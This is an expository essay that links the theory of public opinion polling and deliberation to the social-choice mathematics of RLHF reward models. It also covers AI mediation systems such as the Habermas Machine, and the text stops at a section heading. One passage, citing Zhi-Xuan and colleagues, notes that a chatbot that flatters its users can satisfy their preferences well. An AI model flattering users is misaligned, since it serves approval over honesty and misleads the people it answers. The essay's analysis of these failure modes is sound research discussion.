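Blumer rejects the pollsters' best argument because it is about what public opinion ought to be, and so cannot show that polls measure it as it is. The pollsters argue that elections are the proper standard for public opinion because they give every citizen an equal say. On this view, a poll that can predict elections can also act as a kind of referendum between them, and gives legislators a truer picture of public opinion than the slanted messages they receive.

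Blumer is right about the logic, but the normative argument for polls is a good one. George Gallup and Saul Rae made it in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), which presented polls as a check on pressure groups that claimed to speak for the public. Sidney Verba developed it in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). People who write letters, give money and join campaigns tend to be richer and better educated than those who don't. A legislator who listens only to them hears from an unrepresentative group, while a random sample includes people who would never have contacted anyone. Blumer allowed that a referendum might serve as a "corrective supplement" to organised opinion.

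Some defenders also doubt that public opinion is anything more than individual opinions. In *Toward a Science of Public Opinion*, the psychologist Floyd Allport complained that analogies and personifications of the public get in the way of clear thinking. Arnold describes a field still divided among those who see public opinion as rational discussion, as Habermas does, those who follow Dewey or Lippmann, and those who see it as the sum of individual expressions, as Allport did. Allport's warning is useful against Schmitt, whose "people" can approve of things that no particular person has endorsed. It works less well against Blumer, since unions and lobbies exist and some have more influence than others.

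Better polling can meet several of Bourdieu's objections. Pollsters can publish the share of people who did not answer, let people say that they have not thought about a subject, and begin by asking which problems matter. Converse's interviewers let people talk about the parties in their own words, and much of the best evidence that many citizens lack settled opinions comes from surveys like his. Bourdieu's objection to the assumption that opinions have equal value needs a different answer. Opinions do differ in influence, but pollsters can count them equally as a rule of fairness, for the same reason that elections give everyone one vote.

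### Where deliberative democrats disagree

Deliberative democrats accept much of this. They agree that people form opinions with others and that a quick answer to a stranger may mean little. Both sides also expect better-informed people to have more organised views, and the Deliberative Polls and Converse's surveys support this.

When participants' rankings fit along a shared line, List and his colleagues take this as a sign of meta-agreement reached through discussion. Bourdieu would ask who wrote the briefing. If the organisers present electricity generation as a choice between cost and cleanliness, participants may arrange coal, gas and wind along that line because they have accepted the organisers' question. The rankings would change in the same way under either explanation. The New Haven experiment shows that discussion caused much of the change on revenue sharing, but all the groups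 had received the same materials, so the result is consistent with both explanations. A better test would be to give different groups briefings written by rival parties or unions and check whether they arrived at the same line.

The two accounts also treat group membership differently. A Deliberative Poll seats people with strangers, away from their parties, neighbours and workmates. From Blumer's point of view, this removes what made their opinions effective. A participant who changes her mind goes home with no organisation behind her new view, and ministers still hear from the same lobbies.

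The underlying disagreement is about conflict. Deliberative democrats hope for at least meta-agreement. Bourdieu holds that opinions confront each other as forces, and that taking a position means choosing between groups. A resident of a rich town may fully understand a plan to share tax revenue with poorer towns and oppose it because she will pay more. Discussion would help her neighbours understand her interest, but they might still have to outvote her.

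People often argue within organisations. A union branch can debate a proposal for weeks, change many members' minds and then send a delegate to support the result. Members get both a discussion and some influence. But the delegate also speaks for those who lost the vote or never came to the meeting. The minister who receives her cannot know how many they are unless the branch reports the count.

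## How AI training turns people's comparisons into a vote

AI companies also ask many people for their opinions and combine the answers, though they rarely call this a vote. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to change how it answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and reports that all the leading laboratories use it.

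The people who give the feedback are called annotators, and many are hired contractors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the contractors are unrepresentative, a model trained on their pooled choices does not follow society's preferences. A better sample would help, but even perfectly representative annotators disagree, so the training still needs some rule for settling their disagreements.

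### From comparisons to scores

A language model receives a prompt, such as a question, and produces two answers. An annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers to predict which ones people prefer. They then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model is necessary because annotators can judge only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model might give.

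The Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses the scores to predict choices. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance.

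To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss function, which measures how badly the scores predict the choices. Each comparison adds

log(1 + e<sup>−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))</sup>)

to the loss. If the preferred answer leads by 2, this is 0.13. If it trails by 2, it is 2.13. The scores with the smallest total loss are those under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable.

The formula does not represent disagreement between people. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer y to z, it treats them as one person who picks y six times in ten. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) observes that even if the formula describes each person perfectly, it may not describe the group. Suppose half the annotators value three answers at 0, 2 and 4, and the other half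 are indifferent between them. The middle answer then beats the worst 69 per cent of the time, and the best beats the middle equally often. A single set of scores that matched both figures would predict that the best beats the worst 83 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is only 74 per cent.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

If the scores cannot match every comparison, the loss function determines which errors to accept. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each answer have any score, independently of the others.

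Suppose the developers draw both answers in each comparison at random from the same list. At the minimum of the total loss, a tiny change in the score of one answer, y, leaves the loss unchanged. The effect of such a change is proportional to the difference between y's average predicted chance of winning across all its possible rivals and the average share of people who actually prefer y to those rivals, so at the minimum the two averages are equal. The second average is y's Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers y to a random rival.

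The average prediction for an answer y depends on y only through its reward r(y). If f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z on the list, counting an answer as tied with itself, then y's Borda score equals f(r(y)). Because f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, ranking answers by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

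| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but each colour's average is right. In both columns, red wins an average of 70 per cent of its comparisons, blue 60 per cent and green 20 per cent. Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

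*Jackpot!* calls this result counterintuitive, but there is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Widely acceptable answers may well be better for a chatbot that has to serve everyone. The usual criticism is that they are also bland, and Halpern and colleagues note that answers with broad, moderate appeal can beat distinctive ones.

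Tuning then exaggerates the result. In the ideal case, the tuned model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e<sup>λr</sup>, where r is the score and λ is larger when the penalty for changing behaviour is weaker. If the three colours start out equally likely and λ is 1, the model answers red 51 per cent of the time and blue 38 per cent. If λ is 10, red's lead of 0.31 in the score is enough that the model answers red 95 per cent of the time and rarely answers blue, the majority's favourite. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same result in Gölz and colleagues' analysis.

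Many developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, even if the developers think of it as removing noise from the data. Every share in the middle column of the table becomes 0 or 100 per cent, so an answer's average is now the proportion of its rivals that it beats by a majority. Ranking answers by this proportion is called the Copeland rule. Blue gets the highest score because it beats both rivals, while red beats only green. The scores no longer depend on whether a majority was 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

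*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single annotator judges each pair. The majority may then be just one person, which limits how reassuring the result is.

### Four ways of saying red

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Dowding's organiser could make beer win by adding drinks to the menu. The same thing can happen by accident in AI training, because language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words.

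Suppose the list contains four wordings of the red answer that people cannot tell apart, and one answer each for blue and green. Each red answer beats the other red ones half the time, blue 40 per cent of the time and green every time, so it wins 58 per cent of its comparisons on average. Blue still beats every rival 60 per cent of the time, so it now has the highest score, even though nobody has changed their mind about any colour.

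Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others on the list. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other on the list. In the example, each red wording would get a quarter of the weight, and red would lead again. The three researchers proved that, with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes the other scores, as long as people's preferences vary smoothly between similar answers.

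The repair requires someone to choose a numerical measure of how similar two answers are. Two answers about a medicine might differ only by the word "not", and using a measure that treats them as near-copies would be worse than making no repair.

### Overruling everyone

The proof about the Borda count assumes that each answer can have its own separate score. But real reward models must score answers that no annotator has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. It shows that the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen with a wide family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

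For example, suppose 80 annotators value each joke in an answer at 1, the other 20 value each joke at -1, and all 100 value each cited source at 0.1. They compare all six pairs of the following four answers and always choose the one they value more.

| Answer | Jokes | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Sourced | 0 | 1 |
| Light | 1 | 0 |
| Comic | 6 | 10 |

All the annotators prefer the sourced answer to the plain one. In the other five comparisons, 80 of the annotators choose the answer with more jokes. The weights with the smallest Bradley-Terry loss are about +0.51 for each joke and −0.14 for each source. The reward model therefore scores the sourced answer below the plain one, and tuning would train the language model to leave out sources that everyone wanted.

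The comic answer causes the problem. It beats the light answer by 80 to 20, and the light answer beats the plain one by the same margin, but the comic answer adds five jokes while the light answer adds only one. If jokes raise the score, five extra jokes predict far too large a margin. The fit corrects this by giving sources a negative weight, which lowers the comic answer's score because it has many of them. The unanimous comparison favors a positive weight, but it involves only one source and has less effect on the total loss.

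This error was avoidable even though the annotators disagreed. Weights of 0.6 for a joke and 0.1 for a source, the averages of what the annotators actually value, would have ranked the sourced answer correctly. Modern reward models learn their features as well as the weights, so the simple case does not describe them exactly. Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often.

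### Sixty per cent of what?

Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Suppose replacing answer z with answer y benefits every annotator by 0.41. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each chooses y with probability σ(0.41), so y wins 60 per cent of comparisons.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of annotators gain 1.09 from y and the other 20 per cent lose 5. The first group chooses y about 75 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so y again wins 60 per cent of comparisons overall. But the average effect of y is 0.8 × 1.09 − 0.2 × 5, or about −0.13, which means y makes people worse off on average. The developers would see the same data in both cases and give y the same lead of about 0.41.

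The curve σ flattens at both ends. Someone who would lose 3 from y chooses it about 5 per cent of the time, and someone who would lose 5 does so 0.7 per cent of the time, so the extra loss barely changes the totals. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers cannot recover average benefits from these totals unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the benefit. More annotators would not help, because the problem remains even if developers know the exact percentage of people who choose each answer.

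This argument compares one person's benefit with another's, which Arrow refused to do. It also uses consistency to measure how much people care, so a person who always picks the same answer counts as having more at stake than one who hesitates, even if the first is simply more decisive. But Arrow's doubts apply to the reward model as well, since it also produces a single scale for everyone.

### How much benefit training can lose

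Gölz and colleagues calculated the distortion of several training methods, defined here as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit the model provides. They assume each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and they multiply the difference between two answers' values by a number β before applying σ. When β is large, people almost always choose the answer they value more, and when it is small, they often choose the other.

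If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>).

To see why, suppose β = 5 and there is a long list of answers. About 2.5 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With these shares, every comparison splits 50-50, so a method using only this data can do no better than guess which answer is special. Yet the special answer's average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other.

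The Borda count has a weaker guarantee. Its worst-case distortion is at most the square of this limit and, for large β, at least about twice the limit.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven ceiling for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

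Less consistent annotators allow better guarantees, because their mistakes carry some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. None of these limits grows with the number of answers.

The penalty for changing a model's behaviour can make RLHF much worse than the table suggests. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values the first at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, but two people in every 10,000 value the second at 1 and the others at 0. If annotators compare the first two answers almost exclusively with the third, both nearly always lose. The second wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and the first about 2.2, because the few people who value the second almost always choose it. The second therefore gets a higher score than the first.

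This would not matter if the language model could switch to the third answer, but suppose it hardly ever gave that answer before tuning, and the penalty prevents a large enough change. Tuning then moves it towards the second answer, which has about one five-hundredth of the average benefit of the first. Gölz and colleagues show that such losses can grow exponentially with β, and can have no limit if developers choose the pairs in certain ways.

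The example depends on a severe mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers that the model tends to give. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* predicts that the Borda count would do better without this mismatch. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who worked on the original bounds, analyse the mismatch more closely for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. The paper's subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential losses are therefore best understood as a risk of choosing comparisons badly, rather than a result to expect from every chatbot.

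The same mathematics applies to public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose between them. The site then fits Bradley-Terry scores to these choices. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model may be considerably less useful to the average person than a lower-ranked one. They are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the scores depend on which models are compared with each other.

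### Asking annotators for more

One proposed repair is to collect at least two comparisons from each annotator and record who made them. In the 60 per cent example, suppose every annotator could judge the same pair twice without remembering the first choice. If everyone gains 0.41, the two choices agree 52 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent gain 1.09 and the rest lose 5, the two choices agree 70 per cent of the time, because the people who would lose heavily almost never change their choice. The repeated choices therefore distinguish two cases that have the same vote totals.

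Real annotators would remember a pair they had already compared, so they need to compare different pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results showing that, if preferences depend on known features of the answers, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference. Developers could then pursue aims other than the highest average, such as preferring an answer that gives everybody 2 to one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The extra comparisons help only if the method links each person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count and many other familiar rules have the same lower limit on distortion however many comparisons each person makes.

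Another proposal is to show annotators three answers and ask them to pick the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal whether the people who like one answer also like another, but that best-of-three choices can. Suppose that, in two-way comparisons, each of three answers beats each of the others half the time. If each annotator likes the second and third answers equally, half the annotators will pick the first as the best of the three. If how much an annotator likes one answer is unrelated to how much they like the others, a third will pick the first.

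Developers could also time the annotators. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better to them, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate the average preference of a mixed group from choices and times, without knowing who made which choice. It uses a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. The standard datasets do not yet include response times, though recording them would cost little. However, people also choose quickly when they are bored, and contractors paid a fixed sum per comparison have a reason to hurry.

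### Choosing by lottery

Nash learning from human feedback keeps the same questions but changes the rule for combining people's comparisons. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it works directly with the share of people who prefer each answer to each other one. This matters when majorities form a cycle, since no list of scores can represent one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That cannot be true for every short list of answers, because with three options and equally likely rankings, the probability of a cycle levels off at 8.8 per cent. It is more plausible for a chatbot, which can choose from a practically unlimited number of answers.

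The method looks for a maximal lottery, which assigns a probability to each answer. If we draw one answer from this lottery and another from any rival lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second, on average. In the trustees' cycle, the lottery gives the roof, the piano and the bank a one-third chance each. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so it would always pick blue in the colour example.

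In practice, developers train the language model against versions of itself, rewarding it for answers that people would prefer to its opponent's. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium of this game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in the table, even with the penalty for changing behaviour. The proof uses two straight lines to bound the curve σ. If a person values one answer at u and another at v, the chance of choosing the first exceeds one half by at most (β/4)u − (σ(β) − ½)v. Averaging over people replaces u and v with average benefits. Nash learning's answers are guaranteed to win at least half the time against those of the best permitted model, so (β/4) times its average benefit is at least (σ(β) − ½) times the best average. The ratio of β/4 to σ(β) − ½ is the formula for the limit. In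 the example with the two enthusiasts, Nash learning compares the first two answers directly and chooses the first.

A lottery suits a chatbot better than it suits a parliament, because a chatbot answers the same question many times and already varies its answers. But the lottery does not protect minorities. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the other 49 per cent also get that answer every time. Exact copies of an answer do not affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are.

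### Tests on coffee and conscience

Most of this work consists of proofs about worst cases, and experiments have only begun to show what happens with real preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into a single simulated comparison, trained several methods on these comparisons, and checked the results against the ratings of people left out of the training.

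They also looked at six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, gender and knowledge of coffee. Their method can give different groups different lotteries, while ordinary Nash learning gives everyone the same one. In a second study, a language model playing sixteen characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

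| Method | Coffee, rated by people | Sky answers, rated by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new method without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chances, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that treated everyone alike raised the average benefit but left the worst-served group worse off than serving coffees at random would have. This is good evidence that a higher average can hide losses, even with something as harmless as coffee, but the losses were much smaller than the theoretical worst cases. The simulated people in these tests always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theory guarantees nothing when people choose this way. The study did not test training with a reward model, so it cannot show how the Borda count would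 have done. The researchers also chose the groups after looking at some of the data, and they used only four coffees, while a chatbot can give a far wider range of answers.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for deciding which options a society should find acceptable, as when developers decide which answers a chatbot may give. Using five datasets covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions, it found that rules that can violate a principle in theory, such as protecting minorities from options they strongly oppose, also violate it on real data. This makes it harder to dismiss the failures of reward learning as purely theoretical, though RLHF uses different rules.

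Annotators may also misreport their preferences if they understand how developers will use them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that voting separately on each choice the system will face removes the incentive to exaggerate if preferences depend on features in a simple additive way. So does letting one randomly drawn person's preferences decide. They also show how to maximise average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. They apply their methods to people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies in an accident. Such limits would prevent the 20 per cent in the earlier example from losing 5 each, but only if the developers already knew who would lose.

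### Are preferences the right input?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that these repairs are wrong to start from preferences, because a preference between two answers leaves out the values behind it. An annotator may reject an answer because it is cruel, false or too long, and each choice adds the same amount to the loss. Some values may also be incommensurable. If a person has no fixed way to weigh honesty against kindness, for example, using a single score would impose one.

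Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that rational choice theory provides a standard for whether people's preferences are consistent, but not for whether they are acceptable. A chatbot that flatters its users may satisfy their preferences very well. The researchers therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, as doctors and librarians do, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Annotators would then judge what a good assistant ought to say, rather than which answer they like. This is close to Rousseau's demand that citizens judge what conforms to the general will instead of voting for what they want.

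People disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide a model's training. Somebody has to choose those principles from among many people's preferences and decide which takes priority when two conflict. People might negotiate unanimous agreement on a few rules, such as not helping to poison people. For most others, they will eventually have to vote, delegate the decision or let the developer choose.

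This reply correctly shows that any input from many people needs a rule for combining it, but it doesn't show that all inputs are equally good. If annotators had explained that they rejected an answer because it was false, developers could check whether it was, whereas a bare preference gives them no claim to check. Counting votes can still cause problems when annotators judge answers against standards. If they vote separately on whether an answer is honest, whether it is kind and whether an assistant should give it, their majorities can contradict one another, as the three judges' did.

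## AI systems that combine statements instead of votes

Reasons can't be added up like votes, but a language model can read thousands of them at a time. Researchers have therefore built systems that take in written opinions and produce a statement instead of a total. The three trustees, for example, could each write down what they think about the legacy. Ada could mention the volunteers who would mend the roof for half the price, Ben could explain about the rafters, and a model could draft a proposal that all three prefer to every option on the original ballot.

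### An election among drafts

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it after Jürgen Habermas and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes wording that everyone might accept. The members of a group never talk to one another.

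About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion, and the average opinion is 65 words long. In the process that Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, a language model then drafts 16 group statements. A reward model fitted to individuals uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system does this four times. The members then rank the four winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.

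The members now write critiques of the winning statement, and the machine uses these critiques to produce revised statements. The members rank the revised statements too, then choose between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The machine holds two elections, the first with predicted votes and the second with real ones. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call the first a "simulated election". They report that researchers tested the system by removing parts of it and found that this election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. Much of the machine's success therefore comes from counting predicted votes, even though its output is prose.

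The voting rule is the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its weakest majority. It then elects an option whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which identical drafts do not split the vote.

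An earlier version of the machine added up predicted levels of agreement instead of using rankings. The 2026 paper uses rankings, partly for Arrow's reason and partly because totals reward exaggeration, as they do in score voting. A member may write a paragraph about how much she minds, but the voting rule uses only her predicted ranking of the drafts.

### What the groups made of it

Tessler and Bakker's team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs with some training, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed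 for length.

The critiques made more difference. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People may like a second version just because they put effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine did not use them in half the cases. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques. This is good evidence that people's critiques changed the result in a way they approved of, which they could not have done by marking a cross on a ballot.

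Participants' opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent in the first set. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when they beat the machine's, so mediation in general may be the cause.

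After two thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written themselves. The machine may have put what they already thought into better words, or it may have changed their minds. In 60 per cent of rounds people reported no change of view, which supports the first explanation, although people do not always notice when their views shift.

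A machine that aims for approval could ignore minorities, so the researchers tested for this. They converted each text into a list of numbers, treated the numbers as coordinates, and found the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement's position along that direction. Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the people who disliked the first statement wrote the sharpest critiques.

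This result is reassuring about which side a statement takes. But a person's position along that direction explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how far people said they agreed, and it doesn't measure why they agreed. If the machine had kept every minority position but dropped all the minority's arguments, this test would not have detected the loss.

The machine also does not check facts. If Ben writes that the roof will fall in and the others believe him, a statement that repeats his claim will probably win. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement, and they suggest using the machine as part of a larger process that includes expert evidence.

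Other critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, which private mediation leaves out. The machine's designers reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their views. That is a reasonable answer to the criticism about consensus, but it barely addresses the one about relationships.

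### Who can veto a statement

Chooi and colleagues object to the voting rule, the Schulze method, because it lets a slight majority override a minority. The weight of 0.36 is only an average over many groups. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51 per cent of voters prefer the insult, it wins, because the rule treats the other 99 statements as a single option.

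One proposed standard for choosing among draft statements is the proportional veto core, which the French economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of voters can block a statement if the group's share of the electorate plus the share of drafts that all its members prefer to that statement exceeds 100 per cent. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

Mackie's example of 100 voters shows the effect. Fifty-one rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 14 rank them C, B, A. The Schulze method elects A, the Condorcet winner. But the 49 voters who rank A last can block it, because they all prefer both B and C, and 49% of the voters plus 67% of the options is 116%, which is more than 100%. Nobody can block B, because even the 51 voters who prefer A to B prefer only that one option, and 51% plus 33% is 84%. The 86 voters who prefer B to C can block C, because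 86% plus 33% is 119%. The core therefore contains only B, which no voter ranks last.

To find such a statement, the researchers collect a number of drafts, pick a voter at random and strike out the remaining draft she likes least. They repeat this with new random voters until one draft is left. With 20 drafts, there are 19 strikes. Suppose one group of voters made eight of the strikes, and everyone in the group prefers certain drafts to the winner. They cannot have struck any of those drafts, because the winner was still available and they liked it less. The drafts they prefer therefore number at most 11, since they exclude the eight the group struck and the winner itself. The group's share of the strikes (8/19) plus the preferred drafts' share of all drafts (11/20) is less than 100 per cent, so the group cannot block the winner.

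The result must hold for the whole population and for everything the model might have written, not just for the sample. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts and voters needed does not depend on the size of the population. If a blocking group may exceed 100 per cent by up to ten points, 30 random drafts have a 95 per cent chance of including an acceptable one. Recognising it is harder and, by their formula, takes about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many strikes. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, since halving the tolerance always requires about four times as many.

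Ordinary cases are much easier. In the tests, the language model gpt-5-mini wrote 100 statements on each topic and simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds. Each method had access to only 20 statements and 20 voters. The table gives the strongest blocking group's average excess over 100 per cent, in percentage points, against the chosen statement on abortion.

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
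|---|---|---|
| A veto rule | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A model that knew only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| A model that saw the statements | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| A model that saw the statements and rankings | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| A model that saw the statements' topic and descriptions of the voters | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| At random | 6.1 | 17.5 |

With mixed voters, the Schulze method scored 1.1, the Borda count 0.8 and plurality 8.7. The veto rule was bound to do well on a standard designed for it, and the Schulze method's failures here were small, so the insult example may be rare in practice. The results in the last column, where every simulated voter was a conservative, are more worrying. A model asked to write a common-ground statement from the topic alone did worse than picking one at random, and so did a model that had all the voters' rankings. It seems to have written what would unite the general public. However,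 gpt-5-mini simulated these voters, and real conservatives may differ from them.

The veto core also depends on what the drafting model tends to write. Suppose that in Mackie's example the model writes A half the time and B and C a quarter each. The 49 voters who oppose A now prefer only half the drafts to it, and 49 plus 50 is 99, so they can no longer block it. The 51 who prefer A to B can now block B, because 51 plus 50 is 101. The winner changes from B to A, although the voters' preferences and the rule are the same. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. That condition is hard to meet, because few voters could judge how often a model will produce each kind of statement.

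### A slate in place of a consensus

A group that cannot agree on one statement might do better with several. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) presents a framework of the same name for writing a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents a population proportionally. The framework uses two kinds of language model query. A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, including one she has never seen. A generative query produces a new statement that suits a chosen number of people in a group as well as possible. A statement meant for one member can match her view exactly, while one meant for the whole group has to rely on common ground.

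Suppose 120 villagers write about the future of the hall, and the council wants three statements, each representing 40 people. The system first looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest rating its 40 strongest supporters would give it. It assigns the statement to those 40, then repeats the process with the remaining 80. The last 40 get the third statement. If 40 villagers want to sell the hall, one statement can say so, whereas a single consensus statement would probably have been vaguer, such as a proposal to explore all the options.

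The framework guarantees that no 40 villagers would all rate some statement at, say, 4 out of 5 or better while each of them has been given one she rates below 4. Suppose there were such a group, and consider the first time the system set aside any of its members. All 40 were still available until then, so the system could have chosen a statement that 40 people would rate at 4 or better. The 40th-keenest supporter of the statement it did choose must therefore have rated that statement at 4 or better too. So the member it set aside received a statement she rates at 4 or better, which contradicts the assumption.

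The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to approximately correct answers and to slates with a limit on their total length. Both versions of the guarantee apply to the ratings that the model predicts, so they protect real villagers only as far as those predictions are accurate. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, much as a confusing ballot disadvantages some voters.

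A slate also leaves the decision to someone else. The council has only one hall, and three proportional statements do not determine whether to sell it. But they probably represent what the village thinks better than anything in the previous sections, because they can include 40 people's reasons without having to reconcile them with those of the other 80.

### What a summary drops

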